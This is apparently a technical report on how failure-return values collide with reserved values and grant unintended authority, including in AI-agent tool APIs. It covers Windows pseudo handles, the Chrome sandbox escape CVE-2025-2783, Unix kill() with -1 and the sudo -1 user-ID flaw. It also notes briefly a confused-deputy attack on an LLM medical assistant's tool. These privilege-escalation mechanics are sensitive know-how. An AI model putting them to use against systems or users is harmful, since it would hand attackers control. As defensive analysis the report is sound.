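# Failure-return conventions in agent tool APIs and unintended privilege

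## How calls report failure, and when a failure value carries authority

A failure-return convention sets what a function returns when it cannot do what its caller asked. Some functions return -1, some return 0 or an empty string, and some return nothing and interrupt the program instead. The choice matters little in most programs, but it becomes a security problem when a program passes the returned value straight to a second function that gives it another meaning, such as a real account number or shorthand for "this process", "the administrator" or "everyone". The second call then grants authority that nobody intended.

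### Calls, identifiers and handles

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that software offers to other software. A program makes an API call by naming one of these functions and supplying its arguments. The function then runs and returns a result. Many arguments are identifiers, which are numbers or strings that stand for an object, such as an account number, a file path or the number of a running process.

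A handle is a number or token that a program uses to refer to an object it can access. According to Microsoft's *Handles and objects*, a Windows application must obtain a handle before it can use a file or a thread, and each handle has an entry in a table that holds the object's address and type. Microsoft's *Kernel Objects* adds that a handle to one of the system's own objects belongs to a single process and includes access rights. Such a handle both identifies an object and carries authority, meaning what a caller can do to which objects.

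Many calls also accept a few reserved values with special meanings, such as "this process" or "all users". In a well-known Windows example, some functions take -1 to mean "this process", while another returns -1 when it fails to open a file.

The caller may be an AI agent rather than a program written in advance. The security firm Quarkslab describes an agent as a language model running in a loop that lets it act as well as answer. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can ask the harness to run, with arguments the model writes itself. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs these calls and returns the results.

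### Ways to report a failure

A hypothetical function, `find_account(name)`, looks up a person in a staff directory and returns their account number. Its author has to decide what happens when the name isn't in the directory, and five designs are common.

| Design | What comes back for an unknown name | If the caller forgets to look |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | The number 0 | 0 travels on as an account number |
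| Null | An empty reference where the account should be | The program crashes, or the null travels on |
| Status plus output variable | A status of "not found"; the variable meant for the account holds a default or a leftover | The default or leftover travels on |
| Exception | No value; control jumps to the nearest error handler | With no handler, the program stops |
| Result type | A wrapper holding either an account or an error | In many languages, code that treats the wrapper as an account does not compile |

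The failure value of a call is whatever it returns, or leaves in its output variable, when it fails. A sentinel is a value that a programmer has reserved for a special meaning, such as 0 for "no such account". Null often serves the same purpose. Sentinels and null are both in-band signals, which means they arrive in the same place as a normal result and have the same type. Out-of-band signalling uses a separate channel, such as an exception or an error field.

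The best-known problem with in-band signalling is ambiguity. If a division function returns 0 when the divisor is zero, its caller can't distinguish that failure from a correct result of 0. Programmers call this the semipredicate problem. `find_account` doesn't have it, because no account has the number 0, but the caller still has to check for that value. The Java coding standard from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University advises against in-band indicators because programmers often omit the check, and later computations may then treat the invalid value as valid. It recommends exceptions, which are harder to ignore than error codes.

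The Go programming language takes another route. Go Wiki's *Go Code Review Comments*, a collection of style advice, gives the example `Parse(Lookup(key))`, where `Lookup` returns an empty string for a missing key. `Parse` then complains that it cannot parse the value, and the programmer goes looking for a fault in the wrong place. If `Lookup` returns a second value that indicates whether the first is valid, the same line no longer compiles. (A determined Go programmer can still throw the second value away, which the page warns against doing with errors.)

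Returning a status and putting the result in an output variable gives less protection than it appears to, because the variable still holds something after a failure. SEI recommends this convention in its C standard, on the ground that a programmer is more likely to check a return value that carries only the status. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-252*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a program reads each user's private file into the same block of memory and assumes that every file fills the block. When a file is shorter, the end of the previous user's data stays in place, and the program treats it as the current user's. Exceptions can fail in a similar way if a programmer catches one and continues with a default of 0, which then acts as a sentinel.

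### Three conditions

Suppose a program makes a call f and passes its result to a second call g. Write s for the failure value of f, and D for the set of inputs that g accepts. Write A(x) for the authority that g uses or hands out when it receives x, as a set of entries that each give who may do what to which object. Finally, write I for the authority that the caller meant to put into effect in the event that f failed. Usually I is empty: a caller who could not find the account meant to share with nobody. The hazard exists when all of these hold:

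1. s ∈ D. The second call accepts the first call's failure value.
2. A(s) ∖ I ≠ ∅. Given s, the second call puts into effect at least one piece of authority that the caller did not intend.
3. g receives s. Nothing between the two calls tests for s, replaces it or halts.

A collision occurs when g accepts s as an identifier or a reserved value. For example, if account numbers start at 0 and account 0 belongs to whoever installed the system, then 0 is an ordinary identifier and A(0) has a single entry, but that entry is still outside I.

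The hazard disappears if any one condition is not met. A program in the Java standard reads characters into an array, then writes an end marker at the position given by the number of characters read. At the end of a file, the read returns -1, which is not a valid array position in Java. The write throws an exception that exposes the mistake, so the first condition is not met. In Python, the standard text search returns -1 for "not found", but -1 is also a valid position, meaning the last character. The same mistake therefore causes no error, but it yields a wrong character and no authority, so the second condition is not met.

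Another of MITRE's examples is closer to the cases in later sections. A function returns -1 in place of a size, the copying routine that receives the result interprets the negative number as a very large positive one, and the program copies far more memory than the destination is likely to hold. The failure value here affects how much memory is copied, while in the later cases it affects which user or object is involved.

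SEI's C standard makes two exceptions to its advice against in-band error indicators. It permits them where the designer can guarantee that the program will not continue after an error, which removes the third condition. It also permits null pointers, because C guarantees that a null pointer never equals a pointer to a real object. This guarantee prevents null from being mistaken for an ordinary object, but the author of the next function can still decide that null means "no restriction" or "the current user".

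### One misspelt name

A second invented function, `share_file(file, account)`, gives an account permission to read a file. Its author has reserved account 0 to mean "everyone in the organisation", which has 4,000 people, so that staff can publish a lunch menu or a holiday calendar in one step. A clerk in the pay office wants to send a pay review to Anne Thomson, whose account number is 5127, and the office's program calls `share_file(pay_review, find_account(name))`.

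The clerk types "Anne Thompson". The directory lists a Thomson but no Thompson, so `find_account` returns 0, as documented. `share_file` receives the pay review and the number 0, adds a read permission for each of the 4,000 people, and reports success, and the screen shows that the file is shared. In the notation above, s = 0, D is the set of real account numbers together with 0, I is empty, and A(0) has 4,000 entries.

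The program as a whole has now failed silently, meaning that it did not do what the caller asked but returned something that looks like success. The clerk would not discover this by phoning Anne Thomson to ask whether the file has arrived, because she is part of "everyone" and can open it.

A reviewer reading either function alone would find no mistake. Tests of each would also pass, because `find_account` returns 0 for an unknown name and `share_file` gives the whole staff access when passed 0, both as designed. It is unsurprising that the two programmers picked the same number. One needed a sentinel and the other a reserved value, so both wanted a number that no ordinary account would have, and the obvious candidates are 0 and -1.

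The fault therefore lies in the combination of the two functions, and a library can have many more combinations than functions. One with 30 lookup functions and 40 functions that act on the results has 70 functions to review but 1,200 possible combinations. Changing `find_account` to return -1 on failure would fix this combination if `share_file` rejects -1, but it might break another.

The office's program should have tested for 0, and a code reviewer would flag the omission. But suppose that the first release of `share_file` had no "everyone" option and rejected 0 with an error. The one-line program would then have been safe without the test, because a misspelt name would have produced an error and shared nothing. It would have become dangerous when the second release made 0 mean "everyone", even though nobody had changed the program.

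### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a famous precedent for this, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in its own directory, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

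A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on another's behalf. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy insisted that the code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and that "it became wrong when we added home files license". He also doubted that checks inside the compiler could fix the problem. A test for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and a test for the directory's name would block people with a legitimate reason to write there.

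In both this report's hazard and Hardy's, a change elsewhere makes sound code unsound. The two also have the same root. GNU's *confused deputy* describes the problem as a possible consequence of separating designation (saying which object) from authorization (having the right to act on it), and a bare 0 is a designation that anyone can write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. If a lookup that should return a capability fails, the caller has no capability to pass on.

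There are two differences, and they matter for defence. Hardy's story needs a person who supplies the wrong name, and Quarkslab's definition likewise has a less privileged party manipulating a more privileged component. A collision needs a typing error, or a directory server that is down for a minute. (Somebody who can force a lookup to fail may of course exploit one deliberately.)

The other difference is whose authority is misused. Quarkslab demonstrated a confused deputy with a medical assistant whose tool fetched the records for any patient number the model supplied, and fixed it by making the tool compare that number with the logged-in user's. A similar permission check would not help the pay office if the clerk is allowed to share files with the whole organisation, because the sharing uses the clerk's own authority and access rules do not record whether the clerk intended it.

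### Where the weakness catalogues put it

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), gives each type of software flaw a number. Three entries bear directly on the hazard:

- CWE-252, Unchecked Return Value: the product does not check what a function returned.
- MITRE's *CWE-394*, Unexpected Status Code or Return Value: the product does not properly check for a value that is legitimate for the function but that the product does not expect.
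- MITRE's *CWE-636*, Not Failing Securely: on an error, the product's design makes it fall back to a less secure state than other available options.

The last of these, CWE-636, is also called "failing open", a phrase that was in its title until version 5.0 of the catalogue in October 2026. A system fails open if it allows an action when the check on that action fails, and fails closed if it refuses the action. The pay office's program does something very like failing open, but CWE-636 fits it badly because nobody designed a fallback. CWE-252 covers the missing test but not what made its absence harmful. The entry closest to the collision itself is MITRE's *CWE-464*, which is about data structures. It deals with sentinels that get into data by accident, such as a stray end-of-string mark, and notes in passing that a parsing function that fails might return the same value as the sentinel.

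None of the four describes a pair of functions that are each correct. The catalogue does include chains, in which one weakness creates the conditions for another, and it lists several real vulnerabilities where an unchecked return value led to an authorization bypass. But a chain needs a weakness at each link, and `share_file` has none that a reviewer could name.

MITRE rates static analysis, which examines code without running it, as highly effective against unchecked return values, but according to SEI's Java standard, detecting the safe use of in-band indicators is not feasible in general. A tool can detect that a program never tested a result, but it cannot detect that the next function treats 0 as "everyone" unless somebody has recorded that in a form the tool can use.

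The catalogues also give little idea of how common the hazard is. In its C standard, SEI rates the risk of in-band indicators as low and says this is because the risk is difficult to quantify. In a January 2008 note to its entry on failing open, MITRE says that organisations rarely report design flaws publicly because such flaws are hard to fix. The documented cases are therefore better evidence of how the hazard works than of how often it occurs.

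## Windows: the value for a failed file open also means "this process"

On Windows, the value returned when a file fails to open also means "this process". A program that passes this value on without checking it can therefore give another program full control of itself, even though both functions involved are ordinary and work as documented. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, pointed out this overlap in 2004. In 2025, attackers used a closely related one to escape Google Chrome's sandbox, the restricted environment in which the browser handles web pages.

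### Pseudo handles

A program gets an ordinary handle by opening or creating something. A pseudo handle is a constant that the kernel, the core of the operating system, interprets as "the current process" or "the current thread". A thread is one of the sequences of instructions that a process runs. Microsoft's *GetCurrentProcess function (processthreadsapi.h)* gives the constant for the current process as "currently" -1, but advises programmers to call `GetCurrentProcess` rather than write -1, for compatibility with future versions of Windows. The constant for the current thread is -2.

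The first constant carries every access right to the process, and according to Microsoft's *GetCurrentThread function (processthreadsapi.h)* the second carries every access right to the thread. This is harmless while the constants stay inside the process that uses them, because a process already controls its own memory and threads. The constants are also convenient, since a program doesn't have to open a handle to itself or close it afterwards. Microsoft's *Getting Real Handle to Thread/Process Requires Two Calls* shows that Windows NT 3.1, released in 1993, already had pseudo handles. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* says they made development simpler and programs somewhat faster, which mattered on the PCs of the time.

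A pseudo handle refers to whichever process uses it, just as the word "me" refers to whoever is speaking. If one process sends the number -1 to a second, the kernel interprets it as the second process when the second process uses it, so the first has not granted any access to itself. To give away a lasting reference to itself, a program has to convert the constant into a real handle. The documented way to do that is `DuplicateHandle`, which copies a handle from one process's table into another's. Passing -1 as the handle to copy is valid, and it puts a real handle to the source process in the destination table, which is one of the most powerful handles a process can give away.

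### Why opening a file returns -1

In Windows, `CreateFile` opens or creates a file and returns a handle to it. If it fails, it returns `INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE`, which is -1. `CreateThread` also returns a handle, but it returns null on failure.

Chen explains the difference in Microsoft's *Why are HANDLE return values so inconsistent?* (2004). The file functions of 16-bit Windows returned -1 on failure, and Microsoft gave `CreateFile` the same failure value to make old code easier to move to 32-bit Windows. The 16-bit system had no equivalent of `CreateThread` or `CreateMutex`, so those functions had no earlier failure value to match, and they return null. With both conventions in use, Chen writes, the choice for each new function was "a bit of a toss-up". Two readers of his blog trace the -1 to Unix, where 0 could not signal failure because it already denotes a program's standard input.

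The most obvious consequence is that programmers test for the wrong value. Chen gives the example of a program that keeps an optional log file. Its handle variable starts as null, and the program opens the file only if the user wants a log. Before each write, the program checks whether the variable is null. If the open failed, the variable holds -1, which is not null, so the program tries to write to a file it never opened. Chen corrects this by starting the variable at -1 and testing for -1 before each write.

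His last consequence, the one relevant here, is that `INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE` and the pseudo handle for the current process are both -1. His 2004 example was mild. Windows has a function that waits for an object to signal, and a process signals when it exits. If a program fails to open something and then waits on the result, it waits for its own exit and hangs forever, which somebody will notice. The first of the three conditions for the hazard holds, because the waiting function accepts -1, but the second does not, because waiting gives nobody any authority.

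### A shared file that becomes a shared process

Nineteen years later, Chen published a worse example in Microsoft's *I accidentally performed an operation on INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE, and it worked* (2023). In it, a program opens a file and shares it with a second process in four steps.

| Step | What the programmer intends | What happens if the file does not open |
|---|---|---|
| `CreateFile` | Get a handle to the file | The function returns -1, and the program does not check |
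| `DuplicateHandle` | Copy the file handle into the second process | The function converts -1 into a real handle to the first process, puts it in the second process's table and reports success |
| A message between the two | Tell the second process which handle to use | The second process learns the number of a handle that gives full control of the first |
| `CloseHandle` | Release the first process's own file handle | Nothing, because closing a pseudo handle has no effect |

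The program checks whether `DuplicateHandle` succeeded, and it did. Only the first call's return value indicated the failure, and every later step succeeds. In the notation of the previous section, s = -1, and D contains the program's open handles and the pseudo handles. I is again empty. A(-1) has one entry, which lets the second process do anything to the first. Chen calls it "possibly the worst possible thing" to give away.

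The outcome is this bad because the program asks for a copy with the same access as the original. That is a natural request for a file opened with limited rights, but for the pseudo handle it grants every right to the process. A programmer who had listed the rights for the copy would probably have given away less.

The harm depends on the second process. If it is another part of the same product with the same privileges, it would presumably get an error when it tried to read from its "file", and someone would have to debug it. If the programmer restricted the second process because they distrust it, the restrictions do little to limit it once it controls the first process.

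Chen then gives a second version, written by a more careful programmer. The variable starts at `INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE`. The program opens the file only if an option is on, and it tests the result correctly and stops on an error. But the code that later shares the handle doesn't check whether the option is on. When it is off, the variable still holds its starting value, and the second process again receives full control.

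No call has failed in this version, so a search for unchecked return values would not find the fault. The -1 is a placeholder that the programmer borrowed from the failure convention. It is also the starting value that Chen recommended in 2004 for a variable meant for `CreateFile`, but his corrected code tested the variable before each use, which the careless part of this program does not do. If the variable had started as null, `DuplicateHandle` would have had nothing to copy and would have returned an error.

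Chen doesn't know why `GetCurrentProcess` returns a value that also signals an error, but he offers a guess as an imagined conversation. Two developers need a constant for "this process" that can never match a real handle. One points out that `INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE` never matches one, because it indicates a failure, so they use it. The guess is a little hard to reconcile with his 2004 statement, quoted in the same post, that the two values are equal "by coincidence". But it is plausible, and similar reasoning would have led both authors in the pay-office example to choose 0.

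Chen adds that the pattern is common, and gives thread number 0 as another case. `SetWindowsHookEx` installs a hook, a function that Windows runs when events such as key presses occur. Its caller can name one thread to watch, or pass 0 to watch every thread on the desktop. In an earlier post, Microsoft's *Invalid thread and process IDs* (2004), Chen gives this as a reason to choose 0 as a sentinel, since no single thread can have a number that means every thread. The function that looks up a thread's number returns 0 when it fails. Microsoft's *Thread Handles and Identifiers* confirms that no thread will have the number 0.

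The argument is a sound way to find an unused number, but it leads programmers to numbers that another function has reserved. If a program fails to look up a thread and passes the 0 to `SetWindowsHookEx`, it asks to watch every thread on the desktop instead of one. Chen reports no such accident, but it follows from the two meanings he describes. For process numbers, the same post suggests either -1 or 0. Chen's reason for -1 is that `AllowSetForegroundWindow`, which gives a process permission to bring its window to the front, interprets that number as "any process". On that evidence, 0 is the better sentinel, because a program that passed -1 to mean "no process" would give every process that permission.

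### Chrome's check for -1 and the attack with -2

The developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, had known about -1 for years. In a 2013 Chromium code review, an engineer wrote that `INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE` was "not really intended to be passed between processes", but that "our architecture relies on it". Three years later, Rockot (2016), in *[mojo-edk] Invalidate message handle when rewrite fails*, added checks so that Chromium would not copy the current process's handle into another process, the accident that Chen described publicly in 2023.

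The checks mattered because Chrome divides its work among processes with different levels of trust. The browser process manages the others and has the user's ordinary privileges. Renderer processes handle web content, which may be hostile, so they run in a sandbox with little access to the system. A renderer cannot copy a handle into another process. To send one, it puts the handle's number in a message, and the browser process, acting as a broker, makes the copy with `DuplicateHandle`.

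In March 2025 Kaspersky detected an espionage campaign against media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia that used a previously unknown flaw in this arrangement. The broker's code rejected -1 but not -2. When a renderer under the attackers' control sent the broker a "handle" with the value -2 to pass on, the broker called `DuplicateHandle`, which treated -2 as the caller's current thread. The broker therefore created a real handle to one of its own threads and gave it to the renderer.

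The flaw is CVE-2025-2783 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a severity of 8.3 out of 10 and lists Chrome 134.0.6998.177 for Windows as the first safe version.

No call had failed. The attackers sent -2 on purpose, and nothing in these sources suggests that any Windows function returns -2 to report an error. The case is therefore not a collision as this report uses the word. It is closer to Hardy's compiler, where somebody supplied a name and a more privileged program acted on it with its own authority. The case relates to failure values through the check. On Windows, -1 is both a failure value and a pseudo handle. One of the old tests checked only whether the handle was valid, that is, whether it differed from the failure value, so it blocked -1 but let the other pseudo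 handles through.

Gough (2025) made a short fix, *Avoid receiving or sending sentinel handle values*, that makes Chromium refuse every value from -1 to -12 when it sends or receives a handle. Gough notes in a code comment that there appears to be no official documentation of specific pseudo handle values. The limit comes from fuzzers, which are programs that feed random inputs to software to find failures, and -12 is the lowest value known to cause trouble in `DuplicateHandle`. The function that tests for this range already existed elsewhere in Chromium's code for passing handles. Gough moved it to a shared place and applied it to the newer code that lacked it.

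Mozilla began checking Firefox on the day Chrome's patch came out. In *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue*, the Mozilla developer mccr8 noted that Firefox used an older version of Chromium's message-passing code, so the patch did not apply directly. A colleague suspected a similar weakness in the function that accepts handles from other processes, and wrote a fix before anyone at Mozilla was sure how the attack on Chrome worked. Mozilla rated the problem critical and fixed it in Firefox 136.0.4 and two long-term support versions.

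The Firefox flaw is CVE-2025-2857. According to Mozilla's description in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a child process that an attacker had taken over could make the parent return "an unintentionally powerful handle". The flaw affected Firefox only on Windows, and the real attacks mentioned in the entry used the original flaw in Chrome. The NVD first recorded that it had too little information to assign a weakness type. In October 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CWE-668, a broad category for resources exposed to the wrong party. This category covers the outcome but not the cause, which is a number with two meanings.

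### Whether to change `DuplicateHandle`

The Mozilla developer who wrote the fix at first thought Microsoft was not at fault, but changed his mind after running tests. He found that `DuplicateHandle` treats the two pseudo handles differently when copying them from another process. If a parent process copies its child's -1, it receives a handle to the child, but if it copies the child's -2, it receives a handle to the parent's own current thread.

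Microsoft documents the first behaviour and warns that a process allowed to copy handles out of another process can copy that process's -1 and so obtain maximum access to it. mccr8 quotes this warning in the bug report. In a browser this is tolerable, because the parent, not the child, has that permission, and the child already has full access to itself. The second behaviour was undocumented, and Mozilla argued that it breaks an assumption any broker's code would rely on, that whatever the broker copies out of a child already belonged to the child and is therefore safe to pass back. When the broker copies -2, it copies something of its own instead.

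Mozilla therefore asked Microsoft to make `DuplicateHandle` refuse every pseudo handle from another process except -1, which would keep its documented meaning. Mozilla argued that a change in Windows would protect every application, while a change in Chrome or Firefox protects only that browser. By Mozilla's account, Microsoft's security team replied that it planned to update the documentation, which the Mozilla developer took to mean that the behaviour would not change.

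By June 2026, Microsoft's *DuplicateHandle function (handleapi.h)* stated that if the source handle is one of the two pseudo handles, the source process "should be" the process that calls the function. A copy of the page from about 2024 lacks this sentence. The advice is broader than Mozilla's request in that it covers -1 as well as -2, but the page does not state that the function will refuse a call that ignores it.

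Mozilla's account doesn't explain Microsoft's choice. The likely reason is compatibility, since changing a function this old could break programs that depend on its current behaviour. Chen makes a similar point at the end of his 2023 post, where he writes that in software "you have to live with your mistakes". Because the function remains unchanged, the developers of each program with a broker have to discover the problem themselves, and Kaspersky expects that similar flaws remain in other applications and in Windows services.

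Mozilla had the better argument about -2, because it is hard to see why a program that asks for another process's current thread would want its own. However, its proposal would not have helped the programmer in Chen's example, where the -1 comes from the process that calls `DuplicateHandle`. Passing -1 this way is how a program is documented to make a real handle to itself. The function receives the same number whether the caller wants to share its process or has failed to open a file, so no check inside the function can distinguish the two requests. Only a different constant would separate them. Microsoft advises programmers not to write -1 directly, which formally leaves it free to change the constant, but programs that ignored the advice would then stop working.

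### Checking what kind of object a handle refers to

Making the sender declare what kind of object it is sending avoids the ambiguity. In Windows remote procedure calls (RPC), where one process calls a function that runs in another, the `system_handle` attribute lets a programmer pass a handle as an argument. According to Microsoft, the programmer must specify the kind of object, such as a file, and the call fails if the handle is of another kind. Chen's program would have been safe with this mechanism, because a process is not a file. In the notation, D no longer contains -1 when the declared kind is a file, so the first condition fails.

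Mozilla reviewed its other uses of `DuplicateHandle` and found a case where a similar check already gave protection by accident. A pseudo handle could have reached a function that expected a different type of object, but that function would have returned a type error, and the developers did not change the code.

Firefox has since moved from checking handle numbers to checking handle types. In September 2025, Mozilla's code still used a wrapper around `DuplicateHandle` that stops the program if the source handle is between -1 and -12. By April 2026, Mozilla's tests required Firefox to refuse any process or thread handle, whether pseudo or real, and to accept handles to shared memory, pipes and two kinds of lock. Checking types is the stronger defence because it rejects anything not on the permitted list, including a real process handle that the program has obtained by some other mistake. The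 numeric check depends on fuzzing to find every pseudo handle, and would miss a new one at -13.

The September 2025 code also shows how easily the collision can return in a program whose developers know about it. To copy a handle from a child process, Firefox's parent process first needs a handle to the child itself. The function that opens this handle returns null on failure, and Firefox's code replaces the null with -1, the marker it uses throughout for "no handle". If this -1 reached `DuplicateHandle` as the source process, Windows would take it to mean the parent and look up the child's handle number in the parent's own table. The wrapper would not catch the error, because it checks only the handle and not the process it comes from. An explicit test for -1 a few lines earlier keeps the value from reaching `DuplicateHandle`, and anyone who edits that function has to keep the test.

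### Chromium's handle rules

In the abstract of the conference talk *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, Gough discusses CVE-2025-2783 and a second logic error, CVE-2025-4609, and admits that "we didn't discover the bugs, but we did introduce them". The abstract emphasizes the hardening that followed more than the fixes. That work included Chromium's *Security guidelines for HANDLEs on Windows*, a set of rules for programmers that Gough added to the project on 11 April 2025, less than three weeks after the patch for CVE-2025-2783. The guidelines describe the attack and also the accidental case, in which code tries to open a file for a renderer, fails, and sends the renderer a handle to the browser process instead.

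| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Keep handles in `ScopedHandle`, a wrapper that refuses to hold a pseudo handle | The -1 from a failed open staying in a variable that later code shares. The wrapper also closes handles that a program would otherwise forget |
| Before copying a handle, ask the wrapper whether it holds a valid one; if the copy fails, return an empty wrapper or null | Chen's first version, and the same mistake one step later with a failed copy |
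| Where a raw handle is unavoidable, start the variable at null and return null on failure | Chen's second version, in which the starting value meant "this process" |
| Test raw handles with `IsPseudoHandle`, and do not only compare them with `INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE` | The gap that let -2 through |
| Do not store pseudo handles; call `GetCurrentProcess` or `GetCurrentThread` at the point of use | A constant that travels to code where it refers to a different process or thread |
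| Use `TakeHandleOfType` for a handle that another process has copied in | Accepting a pseudo handle, or a number with no object behind it |

The guidelines also advise programmers to use Chromium's own file objects and message types instead of raw handles where they can. An automated test from Chromium (2025) enforces part of this advice for a wrapper that carries handles between processes. The test puts the pseudo handle for the current process into the wrapper, then the one for the current thread, and checks that the wrapper holds null each time.

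The rule about null has the widest effect, because it gives Chromium a single value for "no handle" that differs from every pseudo handle. A comment in older Chromium test code already recommends null over `INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE`. Windows still returns -1 from a failed `CreateFile`, so that value has to be converted to null. The wrapper does this reliably, but a programmer working with raw handles has to remember to do it.

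Chen warns that null can have a special meaning too. If the caller passes `DuplicateHandle` a null destination process and asks it to close the source handle, the function closes that handle without making a copy. A program that failed to open the destination process and passed on the resulting null could lose a handle that way. It would not give one to anyone else, so null is a much better failure value than -1 for this function.

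## Unix: when -1 means failure, every process or no change

On Unix and systems modelled on it, such as Linux, a system call (a program's request to the kernel) usually returns -1 when it fails. Two system calls also accept -1 as an argument with a special meaning. In `kill()`, a process number of -1 means every process the caller may signal, and passing it the -1 from a failed attempt to start one process has killed every process on a machine. In `setresuid()`, a user number of -1 means no change, which let some users of `sudo`, a common administration tool, run commands as the administrator when the rules forbade it. A program can also keep too much authority if its call to give up privileges fails and the -1 is not passed on.

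### Stopping a child that never started

A Unix program starts another process with `fork()`, which duplicates the process that calls it. The original is the parent and the copy is the child. Both continue from the same point in the same code, so each needs to find out which one it is, and the return value of `fork()` carries that information along with any failure. To stop a process, a program passes its number to `kill()`, which sends it a signal. The Linux manual's *fork(2)* and the Linux manual's *kill(2)* give these meanings for the same numbers:

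| Number | As a result of `fork()` | As the target of `kill()` |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | You are the parent, and this is the child's number | Signal that process |
| 0 | You are the child | Signal every process in the caller's own group |
| -1 | You are the parent, and there is no child | Signal every process the caller may signal, except process 1 |

Only the last row is a collision, because 0 does not indicate failure. Process 1 starts and manages the other processes.

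Suppose a supervisor program starts workers and stops any that run for more than ten minutes. It calls `fork()` on a machine that has reached its process limit, and gets -1. The supervisor's code checks only for 0, which would mean it was running in the child, so it continues as the parent and stores -1 as the new worker's process ID. Ten minutes later it calls `kill()` with that ID to end the worker. The kernel ends every process that the supervisor may signal and returns 0, for success.

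The damage depends on which account runs the supervisor. An ordinary process can signal only processes with a matching user number. If a user called Maria runs the supervisor, she loses her editor, her login sessions and any unrelated jobs, but her colleagues' processes keep running. A supervisor run by root, the administrator's account, can signal any user's processes. On Linux, `kill()` does not signal the calling process when the target is -1, so root's supervisor would survive with process 1 and little else. If the supervisor could still write to its log, it would record that it had stopped a worker.

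In the notation of the first section, s = -1, I is empty, and A(-1) has an entry for each process within reach. Nobody gains any authority, because the supervisor already had permission to end all these processes, but the collision makes it use that permission on targets it never chose. If the supervisor ran under a separate account that owned only its workers, it would lose only those workers.

The Linux manual lists several reasons for `fork()` to fail, including a shortage of memory and limits on the number of processes for a user, a group of processes or the whole system. A machine reaches those limits when it is busy, which is also when a signal to every process does the most damage. A test on a quiet machine is therefore unlikely to find the mistake.

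This happened in November 1998 to a user of the Linux kernel mailing list, whose small program created a chosen number of child processes and then killed them. The program took one second with 100 children and three seconds with 400, but the machine hung with 500. The kernel developer Alan Cox suspected a bug in the new kernel, version 2.1.127, because an older one had not hung.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, looked at the program instead. Sandström (1998), in *Re: FreeBSD & Linux*, quotes his explanation that it saved every non-zero result of `fork()` in a list, including the -1 it received once no more processes were available, and later killed everything on the list. Torvalds concluded that the program was "_supposed_ to kill the system as it is written". An ordinary user who ran it would only be logged out. He thought the older kernel might have survived despite the bug either because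 it allowed more processes, so `fork()` never failed, or because the user had not run that test as root.

The consequences are milder if a supervisor waits for its worker instead of killing it. In a call to `waitpid()`, -1 means "any child", so the supervisor may wait for the wrong process or collect the exit status of a worker that another part of the program was waiting for. This resembles Chen's first Windows example, in which a program waited for its own exit.

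Programs can avoid this bug with one more check. The sample program in the Linux manual checks whether `fork()` returned -1 before handling the other two outcomes, and a program that keeps a list of child process IDs can reject 0 and -1. Libraries for some newer languages return the outcomes of `fork()` as separate types. The section on tool design discusses this approach.

The reserved value is useful against "fork rabbits", which fanf (2018) describes in a comment on the Linux news site LWN as processes that keep replacing themselves with new copies. Such a process is hard to stop by number because the number is out of date by the time anyone has typed it. Signalling every process at once avoids this problem, but fanf's rabbit was running as root on a production server, where the same signal would have stopped everything else too. He had to predict the numbers of the next copies instead.

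### "No change" and the sudo flaw

Every Unix process has three user IDs that determine what it may do, and root's ID is 0. The real ID records whose process it is, the effective ID governs most permission checks, and the saved ID is one the process can return to later. The call `setresuid()` sets all three at once, and according to the Linux manual's *setresuid(2)*, passing -1 for any of them leaves that one unchanged. A program that wants to change only its effective ID can therefore pass -1 for the other two instead of looking them up.

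User IDs on Linux are unsigned 32-bit integers, so they can't be negative. When a program stores -1 in a user ID variable, the value wraps around to the largest number that fits, 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295. Passing -1 or 4,294,967,295 to `setresuid()` therefore has the same effect, because both are stored as the same 32 bits, which the function treats as "no change".

`sudo` lets one user run a command with another user's authority. An administrator writes rules for who may run which command as whom. `sudo` starts as root, checks the request against the rules, switches its user numbers to the target user's and runs the command. The requester can identify the target user by name or number.

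*Sudo: CVE-2019-14287* (Miller, 2019), an advisory published by `sudo`'s maintainer on 14 October 2019, describes a flaw in how `sudo` handled a user ID of -1, which is 4294967295 as an unsigned 32-bit integer. The flaw mattered where a rule allowed a command as any user except root. User 4294967295 is not root, so the request satisfied the rule. `sudo` then passed the ID to `setresuid()`, which interpreted -1 as "no change". Because `sudo` was still running as user 0, the command ran as root.

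`sudo` also logged the command as running under user 4294967295 rather than root, so an administrator who searched the log for commands run as root would have missed it. Because the password database has no such user, `sudo` skipped the PAM session modules, which a site can use to add steps to the start of a session.

Few systems were exposed. The flaw mattered only where a rule's list of target users contained the keyword `ALL` but excluded root, because without that exclusion the user could already run the command as root. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-14287* describes the affected configurations as specific and non-default, and adds that an attacker could run only the command named in the rule. That limit gives little protection when the command is a text editor, as in Miller's example, because an editor running as root can change any file on the system.

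The -1 in this case came from the user who typed it, and no call had failed. CVE-2019-14287 is therefore not a collision in this report's sense, any more than the -2 that attackers sent to Chrome. The two flaws have the same structure: a check treated a number as ordinary, and a later call treated it as reserved. An accidental version is easy to construct, though. If a program looked up a user with a function that returned -1 for an unknown name, and passed the result to `setresuid()` for all three numbers, it would stay root. Testing the result of `setresuid()` would not help, because leaving the numbers alone is what the program asked for, and the call would report success. (The next section deals with failed lookups that leave the caller with user number 0, which is root outright.)

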